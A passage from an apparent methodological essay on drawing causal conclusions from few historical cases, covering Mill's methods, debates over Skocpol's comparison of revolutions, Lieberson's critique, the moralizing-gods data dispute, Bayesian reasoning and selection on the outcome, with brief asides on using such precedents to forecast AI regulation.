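The argument that laws have causes of their own does not depend on how causes combine, so it applies to every comparison of precedents in which people chose the condition under study. Suppose several governments sign a ban on a weapon and the weapon disappears. The ban may have worked, or the governments may have signed it because none of them much wanted the weapon. To tell which, an analyst has to find out why they signed.

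But Mill claimed more than this argument can support. He showed that two nations with different tariffs must also differ in something else, but not that this other difference must affect their wealth. If a parliament passed a tariff by one vote because a member was ill that day, the illness is a further difference between the nations, but it doesn't otherwise affect their wealth. Experimenters rely on the same kind of difference when they assign treatments by lot. The political scientist Seawright points out that experiments with people work because random assignment makes large groups similar on average, not because the people are interchangeable. Governments do not choose their policies by lot, though, and there are rarely enough precedents for averages to be reliable.

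The objection to the joint method also applies no matter how causes combine. Suppose that a nation becomes rich only if it has both coal and ports, and that tariffs make no difference. The first nation in the table is still the only rich one, and a careless analyst would still credit its tariff. To test the tariff's effect, the analyst needs to compare it with a free-trade nation that has both coal and ports. If the free-trade nation is poor, the tariff mattered, provided the list of causes is complete.

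Plurality of causes is a problem for any set of precedents that all had the same outcome. Durkheim's reply helps only if an analyst can tell the kinds of outcome apart without already knowing their causes. Otherwise anyone could defend a theory by declaring each counterexample to be a different kind. Still, one nation that grew rich without a tariff refutes the claim that tariffs are necessary for wealth. Mill would have answered that hardly any social cause is necessary or sufficient, so such comparisons refute only exaggerated claims. They are still useful for testing claims about AI, because people do exaggerate them.

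Of Mill's arguments, his case against varying and averaging depends most on the assumption that the effects of causes add up, yet that assumption weakens it. Mill allowed that an average over many countries might reveal the effect of the corn laws, but he objected that a fair average would need cases with every combination of the other influences, more than history could ever supply. If effects add up, however, finding them doesn't require every combination. In the table, suppose a nation with no coal, ports or tariff would have a wealth of zero. Coal then adds 3 to the second nation's wealth, and ports add 3 to the third's. The first nation should have 6 without its tariff, and it has 5, so the tariff lowers its wealth by 1. With ten causes whose effects add up, eleven well-chosen cases would be enough to find every effect, compared with 1,024 if the causes could combine in any way.

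These calculations assume that the analyst has listed every cause and can measure wealth exactly. Mill believed that the causes in a society are countless and constantly changing, and that nobody could quantify them precisely. His pessimism about averages depends on these beliefs, because the composition of causes does not support it.

Mill did not hold to the idea consistently either. He wrote that the effect of any set of social circumstances is exactly the sum of their separate effects, but a few pages later he wrote that no cause has exactly the same effects in two different societies, because it meets different conditions in each. He may have meant that only the basic laws of human behavior add up, while something as broad as a tariff sets off different chains of events in different places. But historians compare causes this broad, and for their purposes such causes interact.

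A yes-or-no outcome can also make causes that add up look as if they interact. Suppose a revolution breaks out whenever at least three of five pressures are present. Each pressure contributes the same amount, none is necessary or sufficient on its own, and any of ten sets of three will produce a revolution. An analyst who recorded only whether a revolution occurred would find ten combinations of causes and might never notice that the pressures simply add up.

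If social causes do interact, they are closer to Mill's chemical kind, which he thought comparison could handle whenever suitable cases exist. But a result from one set of cases then holds only where the conditions that produced it are also present. A treaty among a few governments may have worked because they had large, visible factories that inspectors could easily find. Whether it is a guide to AI depends on whether AI development has anything as easy to find.

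## Skocpol's comparison of social revolutions and the dispute over its logic

Theda Skocpol said that she used Mill's methods in *States and Social Revolutions*, and her critics have examined whether she did. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution*, an essay on the book, quotes her definition of social revolutions as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", accompanied and partly carried out by revolts from below. A coup changes the rulers and a political revolution changes the state, but neither has to change the class structure. Few events meet the definition, and Skocpol took France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China from 1911 to 1949 as the clearest cases.

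### Two conditions and eight cases

In *France, Russia, China*, an article that preceded *States and social revolutions*, Skocpol called all three countries agrarian bureaucracies, meaning farming societies in which a partly bureaucratic state shared control with a landed upper class. These societies were her causal field, in Mackie's sense. Peasants in all of them resented landlords and tax collectors, so their grievances could not explain why most of these societies never had a social revolution. Skocpol proposed two conditions that could explain the difference, and gave each its own chapter in the book.

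One condition was that the state broke down under pressure from more modern foreign rivals. France fought in each general European war of the eighteenth century, and after the American War of Independence its treasury could no longer raise loans. The king's ministers proposed tax reforms, but the parlements, law courts whose wealthy judges the king could not dismiss, resisted them. In 1787–88 army officers were unwilling to suppress the protests that followed. The other condition was that agrarian institutions left peasants enough independence from landlords to rebel together.

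The table combines her account with a summary by the historian William Sewell (1990), in *Three Temporalities*.

| Case | State broke down | Peasants could rebel together | Social revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | yes | yes | yes |
| Russia, 1917 | yes | yes | yes |
| China, 1911–49 | yes | yes, eventually | yes |
| England, 1640–88 | yes | no | no |
| Germany, 1848–50 | disputed | no | no |
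| Russia, 1905 | no | yes | no |
| Prussia, 1807–14 | no | no | no |
| Japan, 1868–73 | no | no | no |

Skocpol used the method of agreement on France, Russia and China. All three had both conditions, but they differed in ways that many theorists of revolution considered decisive. For example, Russia had an industrial working class in 1917, while France in 1789 did not. On this reasoning, a revolt by industrial workers cannot be necessary for a social revolution.

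She used the method of difference on the other cases, with different contrasts testing different parts of her argument, as Skocpol and Somers explain. She used Prussia and Japan to test her claim about the state. Both fell behind their military rivals, but their landowners had little power over the government, and officials pushed reforms through before the state could collapse. She used England and Germany to test her claim about peasants, since the upheavals there never became social revolutions. She discussed these contrast cases much more briefly than the three revolutions.

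Skocpol also used comparison to reject the rival explanation that some states reformed in time because they had better officials. Japan's reformers acted in the name of traditional values, and Russia's officials, though notoriously corrupt and inefficient, freed the serfs in 1861.

The two Russian cases come closest to a matched pair. Many of the same groups rebelled in 1905 and 1917 with the same grievances, but in 1905 the government could still rely on its army. The war with Japan had been short and far away, and after the peace treaty the troops could return to restore order. By 1917 the army was disintegrating after two and a half years of a much larger war. The match is imperfect because Russia had reformed its agriculture and continued to industrialize between the two revolutions.

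The table has at least one case for each of the four combinations of state breakdown and peasant organization, and social revolutions occurred only where both were present. If these were the only candidate causes, the comparison would be complete. The inference therefore depends on whether there are other candidates and whether each "yes" and "no" in the table is correct. Readers disagree even about England, which Skocpol used as a case in which the state broke down but the peasants did not revolt. The sociologist Simeon Newman, in *Method in Comparative Political Social Science*, describes it as a country where the state had no crisis.

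### What the canons imply if applied strictly

The book provoked so many objections that, according to Newman, Jeffery Paige organized a review of the field around answers to the question "what's wrong with Theda Skocpol?" The sociologist Jack Goldstone denied that she was using Mill's method at all. Sekhon thinks she at best used the method of agreement twice, once on the revolutions and once on the contrast cases, which amounts to Mill's weaker joint method. Sewell and the sociologist Michael Burawoy accepted her description of her method and argued that, by that method, her own cases count against her theory.

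Sewell reads Skocpol's theory as a sequence. A state that falls behind its military rivals enters a political crisis. If landlords are strong enough to block reform, the crisis becomes a political revolution. If peasant communities are also autonomous, the political revolution becomes a social one. He codes seven cases, leaving out Russia in 1905.

| Case | Military backwardness | Landlords could block reform | Autonomous peasants | Result |
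|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | yes | yes | yes | social revolution |
| Russia, 1917 | yes | yes | yes | social revolution |
| China | yes | yes | not at first | social revolution |
| England | no | yes | no | political revolution |
| Germany, 1848 | no | no | no | political revolution |
| Prussia, 1807–14 | yes | no | no | reform from above |
| Japan | yes | no | no | reform from above |

Burawoy argued that England and Germany had political revolutions that military failure did not cause. If so, military backwardness is not necessary for a political revolution. It could still be necessary for a social revolution, since neither country had one. England is also a questionable example. Charles I called the Parliament that began the English crisis in 1640 after a Scottish army had defeated his own. Whether this counts as a military failure against a foreign rival depends on how the analyst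 classifies Scotland, which had the same king.

Sewell's own objection concerns the peasants. To show that autonomous peasant communities are necessary, Skocpol needed a country with military backwardness and powerful landlords but no such communities, where a political revolution did not become a social one. None of her seven cases fits, and together they cover only four of the eight possible combinations of the three factors. The table is therefore consistent with backwardness and powerful landlords being enough on their own. Sewell acknowledged that this gap exists because social revolutions are rare, and that a researcher with a more common subject could design better tests.

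China might supply the missing case. Its political revolution began in 1911, when peasants were not yet independent of their landlords, and no social revolution followed for decades. Skocpol thought the peasants' dependence explained the delay, which ended after the Communists organized autonomous peasant communities in the districts they controlled. Sewell replied that these communities could just as well be a result of social revolution, which the Communists had already begun in those districts. If Skocpol is right, China supports her argument twice, first as a negative case and later as a positive one. If Sewell is right, China's social revolution began before its peasants were autonomous, so peasant autonomy is not a necessary condition. Tabulating which conditions were present in each case cannot settle the dispute, because Skocpol and Sewell disagree about the order of events.

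Russia poses a more serious problem than either critic's examples. Sewell reports that landlords resisted reform in all three revolutionary countries, but in her earlier article Skocpol found that only two of them, France and China, were inherently unable to raise more resources. Russia's officials depended on their careers rather than on land, and they carried out large reforms. Their state collapsed because the First World War overwhelmed it. Since Russia had a revolution, if its landlords could not block reform, the method of agreement rules out landlords' power to block reform as a necessary condition.

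A defender could reply that states break down in more than one way. Newman goes further and suggests treating the causes of each revolution as INUS conditions. On that view, the French Revolution might have resulted from a rigid class structure, a growing bourgeoisie, ideas of popular sovereignty and other factors, and the Russian Revolution from conscription, huge factories and a disciplined socialist party. Newman thinks Skocpol could not reach such an explanation because three cases allow for only two causes. This overlooks her contrast cases, but Newman is right that she was looking for causes the three revolutions had in common. However, cross-case comparison does little to test Newman's alternative. If each revolution has its own list of causes, a factor's absence from France is no evidence about whether it mattered in Russia.

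### Revolutions that changed later revolutions

More fundamentally, Sewell objected that Skocpol treated the revolutions as repeated trials of one experiment. Such trials must be equivalent, so that the same causes have the same effects in each, and the result of one must not influence the next.

He doubted that the revolutions were equivalent, because the Industrial Revolution took place between the French and Russian ones and created a new class. An uprising of workers in Petersburg and Moscow may have been necessary in 1917 even though nothing like it was necessary in 1789. Skocpol had ruled out such an uprising as a necessary condition because the other two revolutions could happen without one. That argument works only if all social revolutions have the same necessary conditions, which is one of the things the comparison was supposed to establish.

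The earlier revolutions also influenced the later ones. The Bolsheviks studied the French Revolution for lessons, and the Chinese Communists copied the Bolsheviks and received direct aid from them. Some of the similarities between Russia and China may therefore result from imitation. This does not make Skocpol's conditions irrelevant, because Communists in Germany and Hungary also had the Russian example in 1919, and neither country had a lasting social revolution. The example was not sufficient by itself, though it may have been necessary in China.

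Sewell thought that historians can rarely find cases that are both equivalent and independent. Royal ceremonies in ancient Mesopotamia and eighteenth-century Japan are surely independent, but the two societies differ too much to count as equivalent. The historian Marc Bloch preferred to compare neighboring societies of the same period because they were more alike. But neighbors constantly influence each other, so a shared outcome may come from contact rather than a shared cause.

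### Three kinds of evidence

The political scientist James Mahoney replied to the critics that Skocpol's argument does not rest on Mill's canons alone. He found three kinds of evidence in the book. Nominal comparison records whether a condition is present or absent, as in the tables above. Ordinal comparison ranks cases by how much of a condition they have and checks whether the ranking fits the outcomes. Narrative evidence concerns how the causes worked within each case.

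Skocpol's earlier article shows what ranking can add. She wrote that foreign pressure on France and China was no more compelling than the pressure that Japan, Germany and pre-war Russia had withstood. Russia in 1917 was an extreme case. Her descriptions imply roughly this ranking:

| Case | Foreign pressure | Landlords' power to block reform | State broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | overwhelming | low | yes |
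| France, 1789 | serious | high | yes |
| China, 1911 | serious | high | yes |
| Russia, 1905 | serious | low | no |
| Japan, 1868 | serious | low | no |

If each factor is coded only as "yes" or "no", all five states count as under foreign pressure, and Russia in 1917 refutes the claim that powerful landlords are necessary for a state to break down. If the factors are ranked instead, one rule fits all five states: a state breaks down when the pressure on it exceeds its ability to respond. Powerful landlords lower that ability, so a state that has them breaks down under less pressure. Russia fits this rule because a state without powerful landlords can still break down if the pressure is high enough.

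Rankings are also easier to adjust to fit the outcome. An analyst who calls the pressure on Russia overwhelming because the state collapsed is using a rule that no case could disprove. Skocpol had some evidence for the description besides the collapse, since Russia was largely cut off by blockade and its army was inferior to Germany's in everything but numbers. But she had no common scale for comparing a world war with the threats facing Japan in the 1860s.

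*A causal narrative?* (2014) defines a causal narrative as an orderly analysis of the events and causal processes that led from some initial conditions to an outcome. The comparison shows that France had both costly wars and a revolution, and the narrative adds a sequence in which each step helps explain the next. The treasury ran out of credit, which forced ministers to propose new taxes, and the parlements resisted and called for the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. If the money had run out only after the parlements rebelled, war debt could not have started the crisis, but France would still have had a "yes" in every column.

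Narrative evidence can therefore help where comparison alone can't settle a question. Fire experts use it when they trace the course of a fire back to a short circuit, and it could help settle the dispute over China. A historian would have to find out, district by district, whether peasants had become independent of their landlords before the Communists took control or only afterward.

Mahoney later worked on the logic of testing explanations against such evidence. Failing a *hoop test* rules an explanation out, but passing does not prove it. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly. Skocpol thought it likely that French officers held back in 1787–88 because they were privileged themselves and sided with the parlements. Nearly all the officers were privileged, so her explanation passes a hoop test. It would pass a smoking-gun test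 if there were letters in which officers gave this reason.

Instead, Skocpol supported the link by citing Katharine Chorley, who had compared many armies and concluded that officers in preindustrial societies generally protect the class they come from. So this part of the narrative also depends on comparison, though of armies rather than revolutions. Without some general knowledge of how officers, landlords or peasants behave, a historian can put events in order but cannot say which caused which. Mill had similarly asked investigators to start from laws of human behavior.

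A narrative of one country cannot show whether the supposed cause was present elsewhere without the same effect. Moore had reason to doubt that hardship explained China's revolution only because he knew that India had suffered hardship without a revolution.

### Why a convincing book is weak evidence for the method

Sewell found Skocpol's analysis convincing even though he thought it failed by the standards of Mill's canons. He attributed its strength to the causal narratives that make up most of the book, which follow several separate processes, such as military rivalry and peasant unrest, until they meet. He noted that Skocpol described this strategy best in a footnote.

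He still thought comparison had been important as a way of finding the explanation. Skocpol had started with China, noticed unexpected parallels in France, and then used what she had learned from both to interpret Russia. Precedents are useful for this, but the cases an author used to develop an explanation are poor tests of it, because the author has already fitted the explanation to them.

The book's persuasiveness doesn't prove that its explanation is true either. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution*, written with 35 years of hindsight, calls her method "a failed experiment". It cites later research suggesting that the Chinese Revolution could have ended in several ways, and agrees with the historian Lucien Bianco that the Communist Party's strategy was vital to its success. If that is right, Skocpol's conditions were not sufficient in one of her three main cases, though they could still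 have been necessary.

Kreuzer (2024), in *The methodological legacies of Theda Skocpol’s State and Social Revolutions*, observes that Barrington Moore and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan revived comparative history in the 1960s without working out its methods. This may be why so many readers took Skocpol's remarks about Mill to describe how the whole field worked, and why doubts about her logic became doubts about comparative history.

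Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, defend the field on different grounds. They argue that its main purpose is to explain particular outcomes in particular cases, and that its practitioners test theories by tracing processes within those cases. Practitioners keep the scope of their theories narrow because they expect causes to work differently elsewhere. This is a good defense of Skocpol's account of France, but it gives less support to her earlier hope that hypotheses tested on a handful of revolutions would gain "a potentially general significance".

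It gives even less support to a forecast. Historians can trace how the French monarchy fell because the events left records, and a forecaster has no such records of the future. A forecaster can take one causal link from a narrative, together with the conditions that made it work. The parlements could obstruct tax reform because their wealthy judges owned their offices and the king could not remove them. Somebody who expects AI companies to block regulation in the same way would have to show that the companies have a comparable hold on the governments that would regulate them.

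## Lieberson's critique of inference from a handful of cases

Much of the dispute over Skocpol's book concerned how to classify particular countries. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, doubted that a handful of cases could support causal conclusions, however well the analyst classified them. ("N" stands for the number of cases.) He argued that applying the methods of agreement and difference to so few cases requires four assumptions: that causes are deterministic, so the same causes always have the same result; that the records contain no errors; that the outcome has only one cause; and that causes do not interact. He thought these "heroic assumptions" contradict any realistic view of most social processes.

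### Three drivers

Lieberson illustrated the problem with traffic accidents, whose causes everybody roughly knows. The drivers below are invented, but they show what each assumption does.

| Driver | Drunk | Ran a red light | Speeding | Another car crossing | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Third | no | no | yes | no | yes |

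The first two drivers were both drunk and both ran a red light, but only one crashed. Under all four assumptions, it follows that the crossing car caused the crash and that neither drink nor the red light did. Somebody who knew nothing else about driving would conclude that drink is harmless.

If causes can interact, the crash may have required a drunk driver, a red light and a crossing car together. Mackie's proof about matched pairs shows that the crossing car was still needed, but the comparison no longer rules out drunk driving as a cause.

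The third driver's crash is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a single cause. It happened with no other car nearby, which rules out the crossing car. The first driver crashed without speeding, which rules out speed and leaves no candidate. If different accidents can have different causes, the crossing car can explain the first crash and speed the third.

If drink only makes an accident more likely, the second driver's safe trip is very weak evidence that drink is harmless, because most drunk drivers get home safely. A recording error can also change the conclusion. If the police wrote down the wrong test result and the second driver was sober, the first two drivers differed in drink as well as in the crossing car, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

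An analyst does not have to decide whether the world is really deterministic because, as Sekhon points out, a fully deterministic process looks probabilistic when many causes interact and the analyst has not measured them all. Historians are nearly always in this position. If nobody had recorded the crossing car, for example, the first two drivers would look identical, and one of them would seem to have crashed by chance.

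Lieberson was too strict in holding that Mill's methods must assume a single cause and no interaction between causes, since Mackie's versions of the methods need neither assumption. Chance and error are harder to accommodate, because when either is present, a single contrary case no longer rules out a candidate cause.

### How often four cases mislead

Suppose an analyst compares two positive and two negative cases, looking for a feature that is present in both positive cases and absent from both negative ones. An irrelevant feature that is present half the time has a 1/2 chance of fitting each case, so it fits all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. With ten such features, independent of one another, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. If the analyst would also accept the absence of a feature as a cause, the probability rises to about 74%.

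A real cause may well fail the same test. Let it raise the chance of the outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, which would be a large effect in politics or history. If it is present in two cases and absent from two, it fits all four only when the outcome follows both times it is present and stays away both times it is absent. The probability is 0.7⁴, or 24%. (The figure is the same if the analyst starts from two positive and two negative cases, provided that the cause is present in half of all cases.)

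If the ten features are this cause and nine irrelevant ones, then in about a third of such comparisons the analyst rejects the real cause and keeps at least one irrelevant feature, a result that looks the same as a successful one.

More cases help less than one might expect as long as the analyst insists on a perfect fit.

| Cases, half of them positive | At least one of ten irrelevant features fits every case | The real cause fits every case |
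|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 24% |
| 6 | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% |

With ten cases, an irrelevant factor will almost never match the outcome in every case by accident, but the real cause will rarely do so either. The analyst has to compare frequencies instead. If 50 cases have the cause and 50 do not, the outcome should occur in about 35 of the first group and 15 of the second, but there are not 100 social revolutions to compare.

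These figures are relevant to arguments about AI that rely on scoring several technologies on a list of features. *The Tragedy of Productivity* used eight dimensions to compare AI with past arms control. If somebody scored two technologies that governments restricted and two that they did not on eight irrelevant, independent yes-or-no features, at least one feature would separate the two pairs perfectly about 40% of the time. Real features are seldom independent, which changes the exact number, but the person scoring can also usually think of more than eight.

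Critics can also go wrong by assuming determinism. The political scientist Barbara Geddes presented data against Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Sekhon replied that the data count against the claim only if it means that threats are necessary or sufficient for revolution. If it means that threats merely make revolution more likely, Geddes's data support it.

### Missing records and moralizing gods

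Recording errors would cause trouble even if every cause were deterministic. Suppose a condition always accompanies the outcome, and a historian always knows the outcome but records the condition correctly only nine times in ten. The condition will appear to fit all four cases just 66% of the time. Errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many cases, but a study of religion showed that errors that all point in one direction do not.

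Some researchers believe that gods who punish immoral conduct made it easier for strangers to cooperate, and so helped large societies develop. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) tested this using records of 414 societies in 30 regions from Seshat, a databank of world history. In 12 regions, social complexity could be measured both before and after the first evidence of moralizing gods. Complexity had grown more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as afterward. In ten of the 12, the gods appeared within a century of a society becoming a "megasociety", the paper's term for a society of roughly a million people. The paper concluded that moralizing gods were not a prerequisite for complex societies.

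That conclusion depends on finding societies that grew complex without moralizing gods. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that hardly any of the absences were known. Of the 801 observations in the analysis, 490, or 61%, were labeled "unknown" or "suspected unknown" in the databank. The original study's code changed all 490 to "absent", which the study did not report. In the 12 regions, only one observation, from the middle Yellow River valley in China, recorded a known absence before moralizing gods first appeared.

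The gaps were also systematic. Most came from smaller societies, and evidence of the gods almost never predated writing or the arrival of literate visitors. Hawaiians probably believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but the dataset records the belief only from the arrival of Europeans who could write it down. Treating unknowns as absences therefore makes belief in these gods look more recent than it was.

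Beheim and colleagues tested how much this mattered by moving the first appearance of the gods earlier. They also repeated the test without six regions where the first record of the gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. In three of the six, the dataset used the conquering empire's population for the conquered region, so the region's recorded population rose from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. The table gives the *t* statistic, which is the difference in growth rates divided by its estimated uncertainty. A negative value means complexity grew faster before the gods, and values between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

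| Regions | Date of the gods' first appearance | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | as recorded | −4.87 |
| All 12 | one century earlier | 3.44 |
| Six without conquest or missions | as recorded | −1.34 |
| Six without conquest or missions | one century earlier | −0.46 |
| Six without conquest or missions | three centuries earlier | 2.71 |

A shift of one century, the smallest unit in the data, reversed the main result. Using one of their statistical models, Beheim and colleagues estimated that the gods emerged roughly 950 years before the first record of them.

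*Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, a response from the original team, objected that this reanalysis mishandled gods who spread by conquest or diffusion from societies that were already complex. The objection has some merit, because moving the date back can put a religion in a region before the people who brought it. But it does not restore the original finding, because that finding also disappears when those regions are left out.

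The authors retracted the paper and later published a corrected and larger analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), which reported that the biggest increases in complexity did come before moralizing gods. In a further article, *Big Gods and big science*, they concluded that warfare and productive agriculture had driven the growth of both, and that neither directly caused the other. They may be right, but the 2019 data could not show it, even with hundreds of observations. A historian who fills in a table of four precedents can make the same mistake by writing "no" wherever the sources have no evidence either way.

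### Replies in defense of small comparisons

In *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples* (1994), Jukka Savolainen rejected all four of Lieberson's charges. He argued that Lieberson had misunderstood how researchers use Mill's methods and what they want to explain, and that his idea of a cause was too narrow. He concluded that a small sample is no obstacle to using the methods.

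Savolainen has a good reply on interaction, because interaction between causes does not invalidate a comparison of two matched cases. The reply on multiple causes is partial: even when an outcome has several causes, a counterexample can still refute the claim that one of them is necessary. Lieberson has the stronger case on probabilistic causes and errors in the record. However broadly cause is defined, a strong but probabilistic cause fits all four cases only a quarter of the time, and a counterexample cannot refute a claim if it was recorded wrongly.

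Another defense is that small comparisons answer a different question. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, distinguish researchers who ask what caused a particular outcome from researchers who estimate the average effect of a cause across a large population. Lieberson's standards suit the second kind of research. Skocpol wanted to explain revolutions in agrarian bureaucracies that had never been formal colonies, and on this account France, Russia and China are the only positive cases. She was therefore not generalizing from a sample that might be unrepresentative.

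This answers a worry about sampling, but a feature can match by accident even when the analyst has studied every case. One of Mahoney and Goertz's own examples shows how easily this can happen. David Waldner compared Turkey and Syria with Taiwan and South Korea, and argued that a state organized to promote development was both necessary and sufficient for sustained high growth. Taiwan and South Korea had such a state and grew fast, while Turkey and Syria did neither. But Taiwan and South Korea were also the only two of the four that had been Japanese colonies, and the only two that faced a communist government claiming to rule the same nation. The comparison gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another, so defending Waldner's requires evidence from within each country.

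Mahoney and Terrie accept that errors are especially damaging in this kind of research, where changing one or two entries can overturn a theory. They answer that researchers should try to remove all error from each case. Having few cases makes this easier, since a historian can spend years on three revolutions but nobody can study 414 societies that closely. But even a careful historian cannot recover beliefs that nobody wrote down, and can only leave the entry blank and accept a weaker conclusion.

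### Weighing evidence instead of eliminating causes

Bayesian case analysis gives up the rule that one contrary case eliminates a candidate. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, and separately Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, have developed versions of it for social science. The analyst asks how probable a piece of evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, and how probable if a rival were true. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

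odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The French officers who held back in 1787–88 may have sided with the parlements, or they may have doubted that their troops would obey. To illustrate with invented numbers, letters in which officers expressed sympathy for the parlements might survive with probability 0.2 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.01 if the second is, a ratio of 20. A historian who gave the first hypothesis a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would raise it to 83% (odds of 5 to 1) after finding such letters. Finding none would have a ratio of 0.8 to 0.99 and lower the 20% only to about 17%. This is why a hypothesis gains much more from passing one of Mahoney's smoking-gun tests than it loses from failing one.

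The same rule applies to a match across four cases. A real cause of the strength assumed earlier fits all four with probability 0.24, and an irrelevant feature does so with probability 1/16, so a perfect match is about 3.8 times as likely if the feature is a real cause. If the analyst had given the feature a 10% chance of being the cause, the match raises that to 30%. A deterministic cause would be certain to fit, so the ratio would be 16 and the probability would rise to 64%. Much of the apparent power of small comparisons therefore comes from assuming that causes are deterministic.

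A feature that fits three cases but fails in the fourth has a ratio of about 1.6, so the evidence slightly favors it, but Mill's methods would rule it out.

Humphreys and Jacobs also combine cross-case data with evidence from within a case, which can help show whether a condition produced the outcome or the outcome would have happened anyway.

Historians rarely know probabilities like 0.2 and 0.01, and two experts may reasonably choose very different ones. Historians can also count the same evidence twice, for instance by treating two officers' letters as independent when one officer copied the other's. A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the analyst still needs a good list of candidate causes. However, writing the numbers down lets readers see where they disagree and check whether any reasonable choice would change the conclusion.

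The ratio of 3.8 also depends on how the analyst chose the four cases. An analyst who searches a dozen precedents for two positive and two negative cases that fit a favored theory will almost certainly find them, whether or not the theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the match provides almost no evidence for the theory.

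## How the choice of cases shapes the result

People who want to understand revolutions or economic miracles usually pick cases because the outcome occurred in them. Methodologists call this *selection on the outcome*, and it can produce a misleading set of cases even when the analyst isn't searching for convenient ones.

Positive cases show how common a condition is where the outcome occurred. To say that the condition makes the outcome more likely is a different claim, about how often the outcome occurs where the condition is present. Bayes' rule connects the two:

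P(outcome | condition) = P(outcome) × P(condition | outcome) / P(condition)

A condition raises the probability of an outcome only if it is more common among cases where the outcome occurred than among all cases. Suppose that ten revolutions all followed food shortages. If half of all comparable countries had shortages, a country with a shortage was twice as likely as the average country to have a revolution, but if nearly all of them had shortages, the shortages made almost no difference. Studying only the ten revolutions can't show which was true. Likewise, a list of successful conquerors offered as precedents for AI doesn't show how common the conditions they shared were among everyone who attempted conquest.

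Many scholars explained rapid economic growth by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes tested this conclusion in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) by scoring developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and comparing the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared in the full sample, because slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often.

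Within East Asia, however, growth did rise with repression, which accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. A specialist on the region might never have thought of studying only East Asia as selecting on the outcome. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast growers. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since an effect might still appear after controlling for other causes.

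Selecting cases by their outcome can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney (1996, *Insights and Pitfalls*) use made-up data in which each extra point on a condition goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. When they keep only the cases with high outcomes, the figure falls to 0.18. A case with little of the condition gets into that group only if something else raised its outcome, so within the group the condition seems to matter little. They point out that this should worry even researchers who care only about cases with high outcomes.

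Sometimes past events have already filtered the cases a researcher chooses from. Suppose every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century was conquered. Every state that survived to the eighteenth century would then have the innovation, so even a random sample of survivors could not show that it had mattered.

The date a study ends can have a similar effect. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would learn that driving up prices was futile. His account ended in 1961, when inflation had dropped to 10% from 84% in 1955. Geddes shows that inflation soon rose again.

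### Defeat and revolution in Latin America

Geddes also tested Skocpol's claim that pressures from abroad, especially military defeats and threats of invasion, "have directly contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises". Skocpol had used contrast cases to test her claims about landlords and peasants, but Geddes found that she had used none for this one. France was arguably the most powerful country in the world in the late eighteenth century, and many countries have faced worse threats without a revolution.

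For a fairer test, Geddes chose nine countries that already had Skocpol's other conditions. In Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay, landowners had independent wealth and political power, and many peasants lived in self-governing villages. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

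| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a war, with invasion or loss of territory | Bolivia in 1952, after a defeat in 1935 | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All others |

The seven defeats without a revolution show that defeat was not sufficient, even where the other conditions were present. The two revolutions without a defeat seem to show that foreign threat was not necessary, but Geddes did not insist on this. Her threshold for foreign threat was higher than anything France had faced, so Mexico and Nicaragua might have been under enough pressure to satisfy Skocpol. She added that any definition loose enough to include them would also include dozens of years of threat without a revolution. She concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different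 answer if she had studied a broader range of cases.

Sekhon noticed that Geddes had not compared the rates of revolution in the two rows. A revolution followed one of the eight defeats, a rate of 1 in 8. Calculating the rate without a defeat requires a number for "all others". Sekhon estimated it by dividing the years without a defeat or a revolution into 20-year periods, to match the time Geddes had allowed.

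| Countries included in "all others" | Years | 20-year periods | Revolutions without defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that appear nowhere else in the table | 684 | 34.2 | 2 in 36.2, or about 1 in 18 |
| All nine | 1,337 | 66.9 | 2 in 68.9, or about 1 in 34 |

By either count, revolution was more than twice as common after a defeat, so Sekhon held that the data support a probabilistic version of Skocpol's claim. Assuming the periods are independent, Sekhon used the larger count to calculate a probability of about 94% that the rate of revolution really is higher after a defeat.

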